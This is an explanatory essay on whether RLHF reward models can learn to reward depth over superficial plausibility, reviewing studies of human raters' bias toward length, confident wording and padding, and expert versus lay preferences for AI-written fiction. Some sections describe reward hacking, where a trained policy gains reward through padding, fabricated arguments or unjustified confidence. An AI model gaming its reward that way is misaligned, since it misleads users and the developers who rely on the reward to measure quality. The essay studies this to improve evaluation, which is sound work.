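# Can Reward Models Learn to Prefer Depth over Superficial Plausibility?

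## What is a reward model, and what would preferring depth mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a piece of text on how good people would find it. Developers use reward models mainly to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became popular because almost anyone can choose between two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most questions.

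People who choose between answers respond to length, fluency and confidence as well as substance, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward all of these. Whether it could learn to reward depth over surface qualities depends partly on what the training data contain.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label recording which of them a rater (a person who compares or scores answers) preferred. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each answer has a hidden strength p, and a judge picks A over B with probability pA / (pA + pB). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r turns this into

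P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The reward model supplies the scores. Developers take an existing language model, attach a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into a single number, and adjust the whole thing to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. The loss is −log(0.73), about 0.31. If the rater had picked the other answer, the loss would have been about 1.31. The correction to the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 here and only 0.05 once the gap reaches 3. A pair the model already predicts well therefore changes the model very little, whichever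 feature of the answers the prediction depends on.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between two replies' scores. Adding ten to both scores changes no prediction, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score ranged from about −30 in one model to about 17 in another. Even two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different replies, "LOVE" and "freedom".

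The more serious limitation is that the label records which answer won but not why. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example that asks what mitochondria do. A short, correct answer scored 1.23, and a long answer that confused mitochondria with the cell's protein-making machinery scored −0.92. By the formula above, the short answer has a roughly 90% chance of being preferred. The reward model could have produced this ranking by responding to the error, the excess length, or both.

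Distinguishing these explanations requires other pairs, such as ones in which the longer answer is correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that the choice of pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. This requirement is demanding for depth, because the data would need many pairs in which the deeper answer is neither longer nor better written, and raters would have to notice the difference.

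### From a score to a trained model

Once fitted, the reward model can rank several answers so that a developer keeps the best, or it can supply the signal for further training. In training, the policy (the language model that developers are training to earn a high reward) writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with better-than-expected scores become more likely. Over many rounds this amounts to maximising

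average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference, a frozen earlier copy of the policy. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers want to limit this movement because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become unreliable outside that range.

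Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the developers wanted it to measure. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute it to compression. A reward model reduces many human criteria to one number, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score equally. Training would not then favour the proof, and the fabrication is easier to produce. They also cite a stricter definition, which counts only cases where pursuing the reward makes the true objective worse. Both definitions are related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

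Lambert describes one way to observe this. Researchers split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This check can catch the quirks of a single reward model, but it would miss a preference that raters share. If raters generally prefer padded answers, both halves of the data contain that preference, and a policy that pads will seem to improve on both reward models.

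### Scalar models, generative models and judges

The design described so far is a scalar reward model, which takes in text and outputs one number without reasoning. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. That verdict can still be converted to a number, usually by taking the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" when it must name a winner (*Reward Auditor*, 2025). But *RLBFF* (2025) puts generative reward models at roughly a hundred times slower than scalar ones, which is a problem when training requires a score for every answer the policy writes.

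An LLM judge also writes a verdict, but it is a general language model working from a prompt, without special training in judging. Lambert treats generative reward models and LLM judges as more or less the same thing, while *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) separates them by whether the model was trained to judge. The second usage is more helpful for this subject because a prompted judge uses whatever idea of quality it already had, while a trained one has also learned from someone's labels.

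LLM judges became popular after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The standard prompt from that work lists depth and creativity among the qualities to consider but defines neither. The judge is also supposed to treat level of detail as a merit while ignoring length, which is hard to do.

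All of these models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, which is how often the model favours the answer labelled as better in pairs that were not used in training. A scalar model favours the answer it scores higher, while a judge states its preference in a verdict. Guessing gives 50%. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) noted that accuracy on older test sets, built from ordinary human preferences, peaked at 60–70% because raters disagreed. They instead built pairs with a verifiable reason for the label, such as a bug in one program or a wrong fact in one answer.

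That made the tests much cleaner and also steered them towards differences that people can check. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly requires a reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. It covers factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. A reward model could do well on all six without being able to judge depth.

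### Two correct answers

A constructed example makes the missing quality easier to see. A retailer finds that customers who have its phone app spend twice as much as customers who don't, and asks whether to pay for a campaign to get more people to install it. Here is answer A:

> Mobile apps have become an important sales channel for many retailers. An app can make buying easier by storing payment details, sending reminders and tailoring offers to each shopper. A campaign also has costs, including advertising, technical support and staff time. Before committing a budget, it helps to set clear targets, compare the likely return with that of other channels and ask customers what they want. A phased launch can keep the financial risk low.

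And answer B:

> That figure doesn't show that the app makes anyone spend more. Keen customers are more likely to install a shop's app, and they tend to spend more with or without it. You could first show the campaign to a random half of your customers, then compare what the two halves spend.

A fact-checker that tested each claim separately would find every claim in both answers supported. If it counted supported claims, A would win because it has more of them. B differs in how its claims bear on the question. The retailer's whole case for the campaign was the spending figure, and B's second sentence undermines it. Without that sentence, B's advice would have no basis, whereas A could lose any one of its sentences without leaving the retailer less able to decide. A's phased launch comes close to B's experiment, but unless the retailer randomly chooses who gets the campaign first, keen customers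 may sign up early and reintroduce the same distortion.

B has more depth, meaning that it gets closer to the considerations that decide the question, while A mostly restates the obvious. B also offers an insight: a correct, non-obvious point that changes how the reader understands the question. B is hardly novel, meaning different from what already exists, because statistics courses cover this problem. A proposal to give each customer a free phone would be more novel but no better. A has superficial plausibility, meaning that it looks like a good answer because of its surface features. These are properties a reader can see without following the argument, such as length, formatting, jargon or a confident tone.

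These definitions leave some room for dispute. Insight depends on the reader, since B's point is an insight for the retailer but not for a statistician. Depth depends more on the question, but people can still disagree about what decides the question. If the retailer had already run B's experiment and found that the app does raise spending, the costs in answer A would become the main issue. A rater therefore has to understand the problem fairly well to label depth reliably, which makes these labels harder to get than labels for correctness.

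For a reward model, preferring depth would at least mean scoring B above A, even after somebody polishes A's prose or makes B's clumsier. The preference would also have to hold up when a policy is trained to maximize the reward model's score. The policy might learn that "that figure doesn't show" earns a high score and start writing it in cases where the figure shows exactly what the user thinks. If the reward model still rewards the phrase in those cases, it has only learned a new surface feature.

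Some existing test pairs are roughly of this kind. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 pairs of creative texts, all grammatical, factually accurate and matched for length, so fact-checking can't determine which is better. The pairs come from the *Beyond Correctness* (2025) dataset, on which scalar reward models scored 52.7%. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared long research reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. The grading criteria for part of the set included insight and depth. The best scalar model on pairs, which had also led the published results on *RewardBench 2*, scored 68%. GPT-4.1, a general model acting as judge, scored 92%.

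The judge's lead is large, but some of it may come from one language model agreeing with others. Language models applying written criteria also produced the original labels, and human reviewers then removed cases where they completely disagreed. The labels also do not separate depth from the other qualities the graders scored, such as comprehensiveness and readability.

### Where checking runs out

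Much recent progress in language models has come from training that needs no reward model. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program has tests to pass, a simple checker can supply the reward. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning has advanced substantially on such tasks, but that open-ended work is harder because success is often ambiguous and has several dimensions. Advice, strategy, criticism and choosing what to research are mostly open-ended.

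Skill gained from checkable tasks carries over only partly to open-ended ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of reward. These choices made little difference in mathematics, where the model reached 79.8% on a standard test when trained with a checker on maths problems and 79.2% with a reward model on chat prompts. They mattered much more on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares open-ended answers and the score corrects for length. The untrained model scored 4.3. Training with checkers raised this to 29.9 on maths prompts and 35.1 on questions from many fields, while the reward model on chat prompts raised it to 61.2. The prompts mattered too, since the same reward model reached only 34.3 on maths prompts. However, these win rates measure a judge's preferences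 and give little evidence of whether the answers got deeper.

Developers use both rule-based checkers and reward models. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a generative reward model for tasks that nobody can verify, with a penalty to stop answers from growing ever longer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V4 also has a generative reward model for hard-to-verify tasks, and that the developers of GLM-5 include creativity among their criteria for chat data. On these tasks, much of what the policy learns to produce depends on which answers the reward model scores highly, and those scores are based initially on the choices of the people who label pairs of answers.

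## What do human raters reward besides substance?

Preference labels don't show why an answer won, so *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tries to identify what goes into a rater's overall verdict. The study used 900 short product descriptions, news summaries and how-to answers, most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. The paper then estimates how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

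Refusals lowered raters' overall scores the most. Factual errors and inconsistency, meaning misrepresentation of material in the prompt, lowered them much less. Refusals are also easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check. Accordingly, agreement between raters was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The effects of bad grammar and harmful content are uncertain because fewer than 1% of the texts had either fault.

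The raters also had trouble judging faults separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a proper answer with one that the same model had written for a different prompt. The second answer was irrelevant, but there was no reason to expect more factual errors in it. Raters still marked it as having more factual errors and more self-contradictions. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole answer and then marked it down for specific faults to match that opinion.

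### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers by giving the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. In other versions, the instructions were to use either simple words or long technical ones. Separate raters confirmed that the tone changed as intended. Changing the tone can also change how many real errors an answer contains, so the three authors carefully checked 300 of the answers for each kind of error themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the raters and the authors found a problem, excluding refusals.

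| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistencies: raters | Inconsistencies: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex language | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

The authors found more factual errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious or default ones, but the raters reported fewer there than in any other group of answers. In cautious answers, the raters reported factual errors a little over half as often as the authors did. In assertive answers, they did so less than a tenth as often, even though they had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

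The figures are fairly uncertain. Each row is based on roughly 60 answers, so the rise in real errors from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. The authors checked the answers themselves and acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. These problems don't explain a gap as large as the one in the assertive row.

The raters' limited knowledge of the subject doesn't fully explain the gap either. The authors found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, but the raters found it in only 1.2%. Raters can spot repetition without outside knowledge if they read closely, so the confident wording may have made them read less critically.

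Complexity, by contrast, hardly changed how many factual errors the raters found, while the authors found fewer errors in the complex answers than in the simple ones. So the raters gave complex wording no extra credit for accuracy, although it deserved some in this sample.

Raters also gave higher overall scores to answers that seemed more assertive (a correlation of 0.68) or more complex (0.53). These correlations don't show the direction of influence, since a good answer may seem confident because it is good. The hidden instructions provide some evidence that tone affects scores. Answers written under the assertive and complex instructions scored slightly above the default, and cautious answers scored lowest.

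If raters favour confidence, training on their ratings should produce more of it. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. Llama 2 13B, which had gone through full reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. Command 52B, which its developers had tuned on preference scores by a different method, sounded the least assertive for its quality. But the two models also differ in size, data and developer, so the comparison can only suggest that the training method caused the difference. Testing this properly would require training the same starting model both ways and then checking whether its wrong answers had become more convincing.

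### What people say they value and what they reward

The raters in that work never had to say what they were looking for. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people first rated, from 0 to 100, how much various qualities of an AI answer mattered to them. They then held conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

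Of the seven qualities Chen and colleagues analysed, helpfulness had the highest average importance, at 89.6. Being factual and informative followed at 88.7, and being well written and coherent at 86.8. Creativity averaged 69.8. The survey didn't cover length.

Chen and colleagues computed twelve features for each of 29,347 answers and estimated how each feature related to the score. They compared only answers to the same message and controlled for which model wrote them. Length had the strongest association. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.56 points higher, other features being equal. The figure for relevance, measured as automatically computed similarity between answer and message, was 3.69. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, coherence with 1.58 more, and refusals and disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. Coherence here means only the absence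 of visible defects, such as text that breaks off or repeats itself, so the 1.58 is closer to a penalty for broken text than a reward for good prose.

These effects are moderate. The best and worst answers to one message typically differed by 52 points. The model that wrote an answer and the answer's position on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores, and adding all twelve features raised that to 25.6%. Substance may account for a large part of the remaining variation, since none of the twelve features measures whether an answer is right or well reasoned.

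Later in the conversations, participants chose between two answers from the same model, which rules out the possibility that length helped only because better models write more. Length still helped by 1.84 points, and coherence by 0.83.

Whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued depends on how one measures those qualities. On average across the seven qualities, participants who gave a quality high priority did not give detectably higher scores to answers that did well on a text measure of it. They did give higher scores to models that *other* participants had perceived as strong on that quality. The text measures were crude (the one for "factual and informative" was the density of numbers and capitalised words), so the first result may mostly reflect bad measurement.

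Participants thought longer answers were more factual and informative and covered more viewpoints. They also tended to find answers with lists and headings more helpful and even more creative. Plausibly, raters sincerely look for informative answers, and longer ones look more informative to them. If so, asking raters to focus on informativeness wouldn't necessarily make length matter less.

It's also possible that the longer answers were better. Half of the answers in PRISM had 57 words or fewer, and another sentence or two can easily improve an answer that short. Automatic coding of participants' written comments found that 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers and 7% asked for shorter ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, so at least some of the effect of length reflects a preference that people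 know they have. Chen and colleagues say that their design supports only associations. Testing whether raters reward length itself would require adding words to an answer without adding anything else.

### More words, same content

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested whether expert readers reward length. They took ten reviews that researchers had written of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference, and made a padded version of each. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned headings into introductory sentences and copied in the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and senior reviewers to judge either the original or the padded version of one review, without telling them that the study was about length.

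On a seven-point scale, the padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on average than the originals. The evaluators also scored four narrower criteria on a five-point scale. Padding added 0.83 to coverage, which may be reasonable, since a padded review does have something in every box. But it also added 0.31 to how well supported the review's judgements seemed, and 0.25 to how well the reviewer seemed to understand the paper, even though copying out an abstract is no evidence of understanding it.

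This is the cleanest of these experiments, because evaluators were randomly assigned to one of two versions of a review with the same underlying criticism. Unlike raters who label preferences, each evaluator saw only one version and couldn't notice that one review was the other plus filler. This difference may matter, because a rater who saw both might notice. In real preference pairs, though, the longer answer is rarely a padded copy of the shorter one, so the filler is harder to recognise.

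*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports a similar test on ordinary readers of AI answers. In the main experiment, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice items from academic subjects and others were trivia. The explanation for each answer had nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths (a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation, and a long one with a median of 115 words for one of the models). Each participant saw only one version of each question, and the researchers spread the versions evenly across participants.

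People trusted answers more when the wording was more confident, and also when the explanation was longer. The answer itself stayed the same, so it was no more likely to be right.

Unlike a bare statement, a long explanation gives reasons that a reader could use to catch a mistake. Steyvers and colleagues tested for this by measuring how often a participant was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants scored 0.57 with the bare statements and 0.54 with the long explanations, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured there being no difference. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78. So the longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

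These participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, they were right about as often as the model (51% against 52% with GPT-3.5). Those who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers, though people with real expertise might still be. The participants were also estimating correctness rather than saying which answer they liked.

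A smaller experiment with a newer setup had a similar result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Sounding deep

The evidence so far concerns correctness or general quality. The nearest experiments on depth itself come from psychology. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used websites that randomly string vague buzzwords into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". They asked people to think about what each sentence might mean and rate how profound it was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

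In their third study, 114 people rated these random sentences together with vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, well-known motivational quotations, and mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The quotations averaged 3.05, the random sentences and tweets 2.72, and the mundane statements 1.44.

Mundane truths shouldn't be expected to score highly for profundity, so the comparison between the nonsense and the quotations is more interesting. Their ratings were only a third of a point apart. Raters did distinguish between the two, and people who did well on a set of reasoning problems rated the nonsense lower than others did, while rating the quotations about the same. Still, a reward model trained on these ratings could predict them reasonably well just by recognising abstract nouns.

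Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that a random sentence can still give its reader a real insight. A friend of Dalton's who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade found the "wholeness" sentence interesting. Dalton could see why, because Buddhists use "phenomena" for passing thoughts, which a sense of wholeness might quiet. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It’s still bullshit*, replied that they define bullshit by how someone produces it, not by how a reader takes it, and agreed that some readers would find it profound.

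Dalton's point about readers is fair but less useful for preference labels. A reader who finds insight in a random sentence has supplied that insight, and the next reader may supply a different one or none. If depth means identifying the considerations that decide a question, such a sentence has no depth, even if it is rewarding to think about.

Later work has mostly looked at who falls for these sentences. *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2019) reports two further studies with 297 people in total, and FORRT's replication database classes the outcome as mixed in its entry *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. It is uncertain whether people who tend to see patterns everywhere are worse at separating nonsense from sense, but this doesn't put in doubt that many people rate the nonsense fairly highly.

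The "Dr. Fox" experiment is famous because it fooled people with a whole lecture, which gave them much more to check than isolated sentences would. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron Fox and had him lecture on mathematical game theory in medical education. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) recounts that they had filled the script with contradictions and meaningless references, and that the actor delivered it with warmth and humour. All three audiences gave more favourable responses than unfavourable ones, and nobody noticed the hoax.

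This is weak evidence. The audiences numbered 11, 11 and 33, according to *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*. They also heard only one lecture, so it is unknown how they would have rated the same actor with a sound script, or a dull speaker with the bad script.

Williams and Ware made the missing comparisons in 1976, in a study that Knight also describes. They varied how much content a lecture covered and, separately, how expressively the lecturer delivered it. When the delivery was flat, students rated the lecture with the least content lower. When it was expressive, their ratings no longer reflected how much the lecture covered or how much they had learned. Expressive delivery raised the ratings and also made them less informative about the content. The second effect is a worse problem for anyone who wants to learn from ratings what good content is.

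*The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) showed the same video to new groups of students forty years after the original study, and every group again rated it highly. But when asked directly, the students did not think they had learned anything. They had enjoyed the lecture and knew it was only entertainment.

The question raters answer may therefore matter a good deal. Hosking and colleagues asked their first group to imagine being the chatbot's user and say how happy they would be with each answer, which is closer to asking about enjoyment than about learning. They also found that people who had just checked a text for specific errors gave it an overall score that reflected those errors more closely. Better questions can't be the whole solution, because evaluators in the peer-review experiment answered specific questions about understanding and support, and padding changed those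 scores too.

### When length and polish are good evidence

A rater who can't check an answer can often reasonably judge it by surface features. People who have thought hard about a question usually have more to say about it. Goldberg and colleagues cite an analysis in which accepted journal articles with longer reviews later received more citations. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, complex wording was associated with fewer factual errors. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an analysis of comparisons by LLM judges, which concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

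The last of these is less reassuring than it sounds. The analysis measured information by how hard the text is to predict, so an irrelevant detail can count as much as a relevant one. Generic advice about staff costs and phased launches would increase the measured information, even in a response to a retailer whose real problem is that the sales figure proves nothing.

Some surface features also make an answer better. Clear prose is easier to follow, and a table can save the reader time. In an earlier Dr. Fox experiment, 207 students each watched one of six lectures that differed only in content and liveliness. According to its abstract, reprinted in the *Discover* blog ncbi rofl's post *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69*, students who saw the livelier lectures did better on a test afterwards. Rating those lectures higher was therefore at least partly correct, and would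 be a mistake only if someone read the ratings as a measure of content.

A high rating for a long or fluent answer doesn't by itself show bias. To show bias, a study has to change the surface while keeping the substance the same, as Goldberg and colleagues did with their padded reviews. Steyvers and colleagues kept the answer and its correctness the same but varied the reasons given for it, and checked whether the extra reasons helped. Hosking and colleagues changed tone by having models write new answers, which also changed the substance, so they needed their own error counts to account for that. Chen and colleagues could only compare the answers the models happened to give. Pennycook and colleagues compared different sentences, so their ratings show how much credit vague nonsense can get, but not which feature earned it.

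If substance is held fixed, a rater who considers only length looks the same as one who gives length a little weight, so a good test also changes the substance to see whether ratings respond. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this for LLM judges with two sets of pairs. In the first, the longer answer adds elaboration but no new facts. In the second, the shorter answer is a cut-down version that leaves something out. A judge that rates only by length prefers the longer answer in both sets, whereas one that rates only by quality prefers it only in the second. Three of the judges favoured empty elaboration but also nearly always recognised the more complete answer, so they had both a length bias and some sensitivity to quality.

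Like reward models, human raters probably respond to substance, but less reliably when surface features draw their attention. The 1976 lecture experiment came closest to testing the effects of both content and delivery on human raters. Students noticed thin content unless the delivery distracted them.

A cue that is usually right may still not help much in training. Suppose, for illustration, that the longer of two answers is also the deeper one in 70% of pairs, and that a hurried rater always picks the longer. The rater labels 70% of the pairs correctly, but a reward model can match every label by counting words. The pairs that could have taught the model to tell depth from length are the other 30%, where the shorter answer is deeper, and the rater labels all of those incorrectly.

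Statistically removing the effect of length from ratings requires an estimate of how much credit length deserves. The 5.56 points that Chen and colleagues found can't be used as that estimate because they mix padding with useful detail.

Length also becomes a less reliable sign of substance once training begins, as Goodhart's law would predict. In the original pairs, longer answers often did contain more substance, but a policy rewarded for length can write at length without adding any.

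Expressed confidence can be a useless or helpful cue, depending on the setting. Steyvers and colleagues at first assigned sure and unsure wording without regard to how likely the model was to be right, so the wording carried no information about accuracy. They then reanalysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, participants' trust came closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But training on ratings gives a policy an incentive to write "I am sure" whenever raters can't tell whether that confidence is justified.

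## Do experts judge depth better than lay readers?

When ordinary raters reward confidence and length, hiring experts would help only if they noticed depth that other people miss and agreed with one another often enough for a reward model to learn a consistent preference. Expertise doesn't guarantee either. In an experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, researchers gave padded reviews higher marks.

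The most detailed comparisons of experts and lay readers come from creative writing. Literary quality differs from depth, but it is similarly hard to rate, because raters can't judge it by checking facts and may prefer a smooth text to a better one.

### The same pairs, two kinds of reader

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions: twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the excerpt should contain. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors, making a separate version for each.

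The 28 writers, along with 516 general readers with college degrees, then compared human excerpts with AI ones without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Half of the 10,920 judgments were about writing quality and half about faithfulness to the author's style. For plain prompting, the share choosing AI is an average over the three models.

| Judged on | AI method | Readers | Odds ratio | Chose AI | Kappa |
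|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Prompting | Trained | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 |
| Quality | Prompting | General | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Quality | Fine-tuning | Trained | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| Quality | Fine-tuning | General | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Style | Prompting | Trained | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 |
| Style | Prompting | General | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Style | Fine-tuning | Trained | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
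| Style | Fine-tuning | General | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratio here is the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt divided by the odds that they chose the human one, so 1 means no preference. If 58% choose AI, those odds are 58/42 (1.38) and 42/58 (0.72), and the ratio is about 1.9. This makes preferences look larger than they are. An odds ratio of 8.16 means that 74% of readers chose AI, which is about three to one rather than eight to one.

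Kappa measures how far readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two options, chance agreement is about 50%. On the quality of prompted excerpts, two trained readers therefore agreed roughly 70% of the time, and two general readers roughly 54%. As a group, the general readers had a clear but weak preference for the AI excerpts, so they weren't choosing at random, but their choices otherwise varied from reader to reader.

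Under plain prompting, the two groups had opposite preferences. The trained readers disliked some models' prose more than others', choosing Claude's excerpts 43% of the time and those of the other two models 19%. All three models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the difference between the two groups is still informative.

Training may not explain all of the difference in agreement. The trained readers earned $75 for every ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the trained readers may also have taken more care.

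The reasons experts and lay readers gave suggest that they were also looking for different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers mostly praised writing that flowed or was easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, although he was known for long sentences. Experts wrote longer reasons (126 words on average, compared with 79), quoted particular lines and asked what those lines did for the narrator or the theme. Two experts who read the same imitations of Annie Ernaux both objected that one imitation explained too much. A reader has to follow the passage to notice that fault, so the objection is a better sign of attention to substance than praise for flow.

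### Can a model learn expert taste?

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' preference. Chakrabarty and Dhillon used the majority choice of three experts for each pair of excerpts. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was prompted, but preferred the AI excerpt in 62.2% of pairs when it was fine-tuned. The 82.7% is higher than the 73% of individual choices because a majority vote leaves out minority choices. Both papers appear to use the same experts and excerpts, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

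GPT-4o's training included no expert verdicts, so the results don't show that it learned expert taste. The researchers cut each author's books into passages, had a model summarise each passage, and trained GPT-4o to write the passage from the summary. They left out the passages that the test was based on. This taught GPT-4o to imitate books that editors and prize juries had already selected. The experiment didn't test whether a model could make such selections itself, which is what a reward model has to do.

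It also provides little evidence about how readers judge ideas, because the instructions supplied the content of every excerpt and readers were told to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness when rating quality.

The trained readers were partly responding to a recognisable AI style when they judged the prompted excerpts. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97% of those excerpts and none of the human ones. The higher an excerpt's AI-likelihood score, the less often trained readers chose it. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect.

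This is a problem for training a reward model on such labels. A model that only detected AI prose and preferred the other excerpt would have matched about 73% of the trained readers' choices without assessing the quality of the writing. Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts, so on those the model would have been close to guessing.

The agreement figures give some reason to think expert taste goes beyond this. On the fine-tuned pairs, trained readers split more evenly between AI and human writing, but their agreement on quality (kappa) rose from 0.41 to 0.67. They largely agreed on which pairs had the better AI excerpt, even though the AI no longer wrote in its usual style. A reward model could in principle learn from judgments that consistent. But there were only 90 fine-tuned pairs, built from 30 AI excerpts, so a few very good or very bad excerpts may have raised the agreement.

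Readers from similar programmes may also agree because they learned the same preferences. In a later interview, one of the writers said that the degree "pushes you to write in this very specific and sort of odd way". After learning which excerpts came from AI, another worried about having looked mainly for readability. If so, some of the experts used the same cue as the general readers.

### What each group gives weight to

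In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five earlier datasets containing 1,471 stories and ratings from 101 readers. They measured 17 properties of each story, such as sentence length, vocabulary, range of topics and variation in sentiment. For each reader, they trained a classifier to predict which of two stories that reader had rated higher, and recorded how much each property contributed to the predictions. They then sorted the readers into two clusters by these contributions, without using information about who was an expert.

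One cluster consisted mainly of lay readers, whose choices depended more on sentence length and structure, vocabulary and readability. The other consisted mainly of experts, whose choices depended more on the range of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and sentiment. Literature students were spread across both clusters. The human stories that experts favoured tended to be less cheerful than the AI stories and to have looser links between neighbouring sentences, which would have lowered their scores on a simple measure of coherence.

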